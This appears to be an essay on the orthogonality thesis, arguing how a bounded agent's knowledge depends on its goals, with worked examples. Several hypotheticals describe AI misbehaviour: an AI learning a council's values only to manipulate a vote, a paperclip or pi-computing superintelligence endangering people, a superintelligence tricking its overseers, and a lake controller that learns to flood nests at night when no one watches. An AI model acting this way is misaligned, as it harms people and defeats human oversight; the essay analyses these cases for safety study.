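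An agent with full runtime orthogonality has a world model, a planner and a reward function that engineers can replace separately. This flexibility takes a lot of computation. If the birdwatcher plans ten steps ahead and has four choices at each step, she has to compare over a million sequences (4¹⁰). She could instead work out good habits once and follow them, going to the estuary on clear mornings and the reed beds in fog. Following habits is much quicker, but they would be useless if she took up cycling, whereas a planner could start again with the new goal.

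An agent can save more resources by not learning a separate world model at all. *Orthogonality is expensive* gives the example of early deep Q-learning, the method behind the DQN networks that learned mazes and Atari games. According to the essay, a network that learns only from reward ignores whatever doesn't affect that reward, and nobody can recover this information from the network later. Learning everything that might matter for some goal takes a lot of resources, and the theorems on reward-free exploration measured part of that requirement. The essay therefore treats full orthogonality as one end of a scale, and suggests that most real systems probably fall between the two ends.

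The trade-off is real, but the information is not always lost. The DQN networks kept enough from one game to learn most others faster. When every frame clearly showed all four hidden variables, Vakalis's networks stored them all, whatever the reward. Saving resources also favours specialisation only when designers want an agent for a narrow set of tasks. A company that sells one model to thousands of customers has a strong reason to pay for breadth.

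Specialisation makes it hard to switch an agent's goal, but that doesn't refute strong orthogonality either, because the thesis compares agents that each have their own goal from the start. A paperclip agent that knows only what paperclips require takes no more resources to build than a birdwatching agent that knows only what birdwatching requires, since neither has to store information that only the other would use.

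Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, goes further, arguing that any intelligence separated from values would face the frame problem, the problem of finding what is relevant among more possibilities than anyone could check. Even 24 considerations with two possible outcomes each combine in almost 17 million ways, and a real decision involves many more. Animals avoid the problem because evolution gave them internal guides that stand in for natural selection. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry before it can be killed by it. Heylighen argues that language models get their guides from human writing, which gives them human values along with human knowledge, and concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to them.

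His argument supports the claim that a bounded agent needs something to direct its attention, but it doesn't establish that human values have to do this. A wish for paperclips also makes some things relevant, such as the price of steel, and others irrelevant, such as the song of a warbler. The farmer could find out from his score alone which of two facts mattered, although with a million facts he would have needed a good starting guess. Human writing is an excellent source of such guesses, and an agent could use it to learn what tends to matter without wanting what the writers wanted.

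### The defence that the thesis is only about possibility

In *General purpose intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong concedes that the "Orthogonality thesis, taken literally, is false." Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. An agent that wanted to be an idiot, for example, would not stay clever for long. Other goals are too complex, for instance if the agent would need five years to check whether it had achieved them. He defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any goal, apart from goals like these.

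His main argument applies to agents with limited resources. He imagines asking a being with unlimited computation to design an agent that could exist in our world and would pursue some goal *G* there as well as possible. If the being can succeed, such an agent is possible, whether or not anyone ever builds it. Someone who denies the thesis for *G* must hold that this being would fail, and that a human society would also fail after a million years of trying.

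Armstrong's argument for the orthogonality thesis holds up against the bounded-agent objection partly because a designer can fit an agent's knowledge to its goal. The designer would give agents with different goals different world models. For example, it would give a paperclip agent a thorough knowledge of steel and leave out birdsong, since storing facts about birdsong would use memory without producing any paperclips.

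This argument has a gap, because the best agent for a goal may not be very intelligent. If a lake stays level whenever its gate is shut, the unlimited designer might produce a bolt that holds the gate shut. To get a highly intelligent agent that wants a level lake, the designer would have to add abilities that the goal doesn't require. That combination is still possible, but a simpler agent would achieve the goal with fewer resources. Limited resources therefore create a link between goals and intelligence when the goals are undemanding.

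Armstrong also imagines an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions. Connecting it to an ordinary AI with goal *G* would produce a superintelligent agent with that goal, since the AI could ask what each of its actions would lead to. This is the standard picture of an agent, in which the world model is separate from the goal. A bounded oracle, however, would have learned some subjects better than others. If its builders had trained it on questions about medicine, an agent that wanted paperclips would get worse advice from it than an agent that wanted to cure malaria.

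*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that people often go from the claim that strange combinations of intelligence and goals are possible to the much stronger claim that the two are independent, so that an agent's intelligence tells us nothing about what it wants. In an informal poll, 14 of 16 people took the thesis to imply little or no relationship between the two. A differently worded poll got the opposite result, with 10 of 13 choosing answers about what is theoretically possible, so together the polls show little except that the name confuses people. According to the essay, Bostrom's and Armstrong's papers show almost nothing about how strong the relationship is in practice.

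The same distinction between possibility and independence applies to knowledge. An agent could want only birds and know the gradient of every street in town. Independence is the stronger claim that learning what an agent knows gives no clue to what it wants. Suppose that nine in ten cyclists know the gradient of Station Road, but only one in ten birdwatchers does. If a stranger is equally likely to be either, and turns out to know the gradient, the chance that he is a cyclist rises from 50% to 90%. Knowledge and goals are therefore not independent in this example, although a birdwatcher could still know every gradient.

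### What the paperclip payment shows

Yudkowsky compares people whom aliens pay to make paperclips with an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake. This comparison shows more about knowledge than the possibility defence does. The payment would give us a reason to learn metallurgy, logistics and anything else that increased the number of paperclips. We would also keep eating, since hungry people make fewer paperclips.

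Any fact can come to matter to an agent, because circumstances can always connect it to something the agent wants. The log of local bird sightings is worth nothing to the cyclist. But if somebody offers him £50 for finding the bittern, he can expect £30 by trying the reed beds without the log and £50 by reading it first. The log is then worth £20 to him, and he wants to read it for the same reason as the birdwatcher.

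But the connection has to exist, and the agent has to notice it. Yudkowsky's reply that a competent paperclip maximiser would see the use of electromagnetism is convincing for an agent that is at least as good as its critics at everything. A bounded agent can be excellent at most of its work and still miss what an outsider sees easily, as when radiologists searching for lung nodules overlooked a breast mass.

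Taylor accepts the comparison between being paid for paperclips and wanting them, but notes that it replaces a strange goal with a strange belief. An agent's behaviour often doesn't show which of the two it has. One birdwatcher might think the bittern is at the reed beds with probability 0.6 and at the lake with probability 0.4, and value a sighting at 1 in either place. Another might think both places equally likely, but value a sighting at 1.2 at the reed beds and 0.8 at the lake. Both expect a value of 0.6 from the reed beds and 0.4 from the lake, so they make the same choice even though their beliefs and values differ. The researchers who recovered an agent's beliefs from its bets avoided this problem by telling the agent what its goal was.

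People paid by aliens to make paperclips would have a reason to learn whether the aliens keep their promises, how they count damaged paperclips and what else they might pay for. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could ignore these things unless the aliens could help it make more. So although the two would be equally good at making paperclips, they would know somewhat different things.

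### Knowledge that serves most goals

Defenders of the thesis can also reply that much knowledge is useful whatever an agent's goals are. In his account of instrumental convergence, Bostrom expects most intelligent agents to value better reasoning and many kinds of information as means to their goals, because these improve their decisions.

However, Bostrom lists so many exceptions in the same passage that it could serve as a statement of the bounded-agent objection. He writes that the usefulness of an ability depends on the agent's final goals and situation. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little need to know things itself. If knowledge takes time to acquire or space to store, an agent might prefer to have less of it. His example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

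Tarsney's work helps to show how much these exceptions matter. He treats information as one form of power and asks whether power is useful for most final goals. To represent ignorance of an agent's goal, he imagines drawing the goal at random, so that every outcome is equally likely to be the one the agent wants. He concludes that the claim that agents will tend to seek power is partly true, but that one often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. The claim is more useful for predicting what agents will do when they have a good chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute power.

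The weather forecast example from Blackwell's theory gives a similar result for information. Suppose fog, a gale and clear weather are equally likely, and all we know about an agent is that its plans are equally likely to depend on any one of the three. A third of such agents would want the fog forecast, a third would want the gale forecast, and the rest would find neither useful alone. We can predict that no agent would prefer either forecast to a free and complete one. But bounded agents usually have to choose which partial source to pay for, and we can't predict that choice.

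What an agent learns depends heavily on how ambitious its goal is. Bostrom considers an agent that wants only to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it might keep checking its count if checking had no disadvantages. But suppose each check uses resources worth 0.0001 of the whole goal, the initial chance of a mistake is 1%, and each check removes nine-tenths of the remaining chance. The first check is worth 0.009, the second 0.0009 and the third only 0.00009, so the agent stops after two, having learned only about its 32 paperclips.

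An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible needs mines, power stations, ships, and ways of dealing with anyone who wants the same steel. Bostrom thinks that an agent with a goal like this would place a very high value on improving its own mind if it had a chance of becoming the first superintelligence. It would have so many subgoals that its knowledge would overlap heavily with that of an equally capable agent that wanted as much happiness as possible. The theorems on many goals make this reasoning precise. Arguments about catastrophic risk are mostly about agents of this kind, so knowledge depends less on goals in the systems that cause the most worry than in modest ones.

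### Whether an agent with alien goals would know what people value

Yudkowsky's paperclip maximiser can predict extremely accurately what people will say and think about right and wrong, but this knowledge doesn't motivate it to act differently. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues against strong orthogonality but agrees that a system could model human morality perfectly without adopting it. Whether a bounded agent would put in the effort to learn human morality that well is a separate question.

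An AI that has to persuade people will study what they value, even if it doesn't care about them. Suppose an AI wants paperclips and needs a town council's permission for a wire factory that would make a million of them. It can present the factory as a source of jobs or as a way to pay for cleaning up the river, and it thinks the council is equally likely to care more about jobs or the river. It has an 80% chance of getting permission if its pitch matches the council's priority and a 20% chance otherwise. If it guesses, it has a 50% chance of success. If it first finds out what the council cares about more, it has an 80% chance, so this knowledge is worth 300,000 paperclips on average.

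The AI will study those values only as far as its own goal requires, which means far enough to predict the vote. The factory might destroy a view that the residents would miss badly, but if nobody thinks of this before the vote, the AI can ignore it. Its model of the council would be value equivalent for getting permission but wrong about what would make the residents' lives go well. Heylighen stresses that most human values are implicit, so people rely on them without being able to list them. He retells the legend of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and forgot that he also wanted to eat. An agent that needed Midas's agreement only once would have no reason to remind him, but one that had to work with him for years would have to learn that he needed to eat.

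An AI built from a language model differs because it would not have to decide whether to study people. Its pretraining text is full of people praising, blaming, apologising and regretting, and it has to predict all of this before it has any other goal. Later training seems to affect which facts a model readily produces more than which facts it stores. An agent that started as a language model and then acquired the goal of making paperclips would therefore probably already know a lot about human values, including some that people seldom state. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what both kind and cruel people write, which requires it to represent both sets of values but not to adopt either. This is a reason to doubt Heylighen's stronger claim that these models absorb the values themselves.

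A controller with a narrow goal could remain ignorant of what people value. Suppose a system controls the sluice gate of a lake, learns from experience, and loses a point for every centimetre the water is away from its target level. After heavy rain, opening the gate fully keeps the error to 1 cm, while opening it gradually lets the error reach 2 cm. Opening it fully also floods a meadow downstream where rare birds nest, and the people of the town love those birds. The controller would open the gate fully whether or not it knew this, so knowing it would not improve its score. If it has limited memory and few sensors, it may never learn about the birds or how people feel about them.

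### Why ignorance would not make a system safe

The controller destroys the nests without knowing that anyone values them. To cause this kind of harm, an agent needs only a goal that leaves something out and the power to act on that goal. Bostrom's example is a superintelligence whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. Even without understanding what people would lose, it could endanger them because they might interfere with it and because their bodies and planet contain materials for more computers.

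An AI that couldn't predict people would be less dangerous in some ways, because it would be bad at deceiving or manipulating them. Armstrong suggests that a committee of human-level AIs might check a superintelligence's actions, and he thinks this fails only if the superintelligence can trick or seduce its overseers, however thorough they are. That would be much harder for an AI that knew nothing about them.

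This protection lasts only as long as people don't affect what the system is trying to do, and an attempt to control it ends that condition. Suppose a warden watches the meadow by day. When the gate opens fully, she notices the water half the time and phones an engineer, who takes over the gate for a day and lets the level drift by 10 cm. At night nobody sees the flood, and the water has drained away by morning. The controller's expected losses are now:

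| What the controller does | Points lost | Nests |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the gate fully by day | 1 + ½ × 10 = 6 | Flooded |
| Opens the gate gradually | 2 | Safe |
| Opens the gate fully at night | 1 | Flooded |

The engineer's intervention gives the controller a reason to learn when people are watching. It can learn this by trial and error, without knowing what a warden is or why she phones. If the engineer had also deducted two points for every flooded nest, the controller would have had a reason to open the gate gradually. A controller that had finished learning before the warden arrived would keep opening the gate by day.

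Ignorance also makes it harder to correct a system that is willing to be corrected. Someone could instruct the controller to maintain the lake's level without harming anything people care about, and give it every reason to obey. It would still flood the meadow, because it has no means of finding out that the nests are there or that losing them would count as harm. Its original goal gave it no reason to acquire that knowledge.
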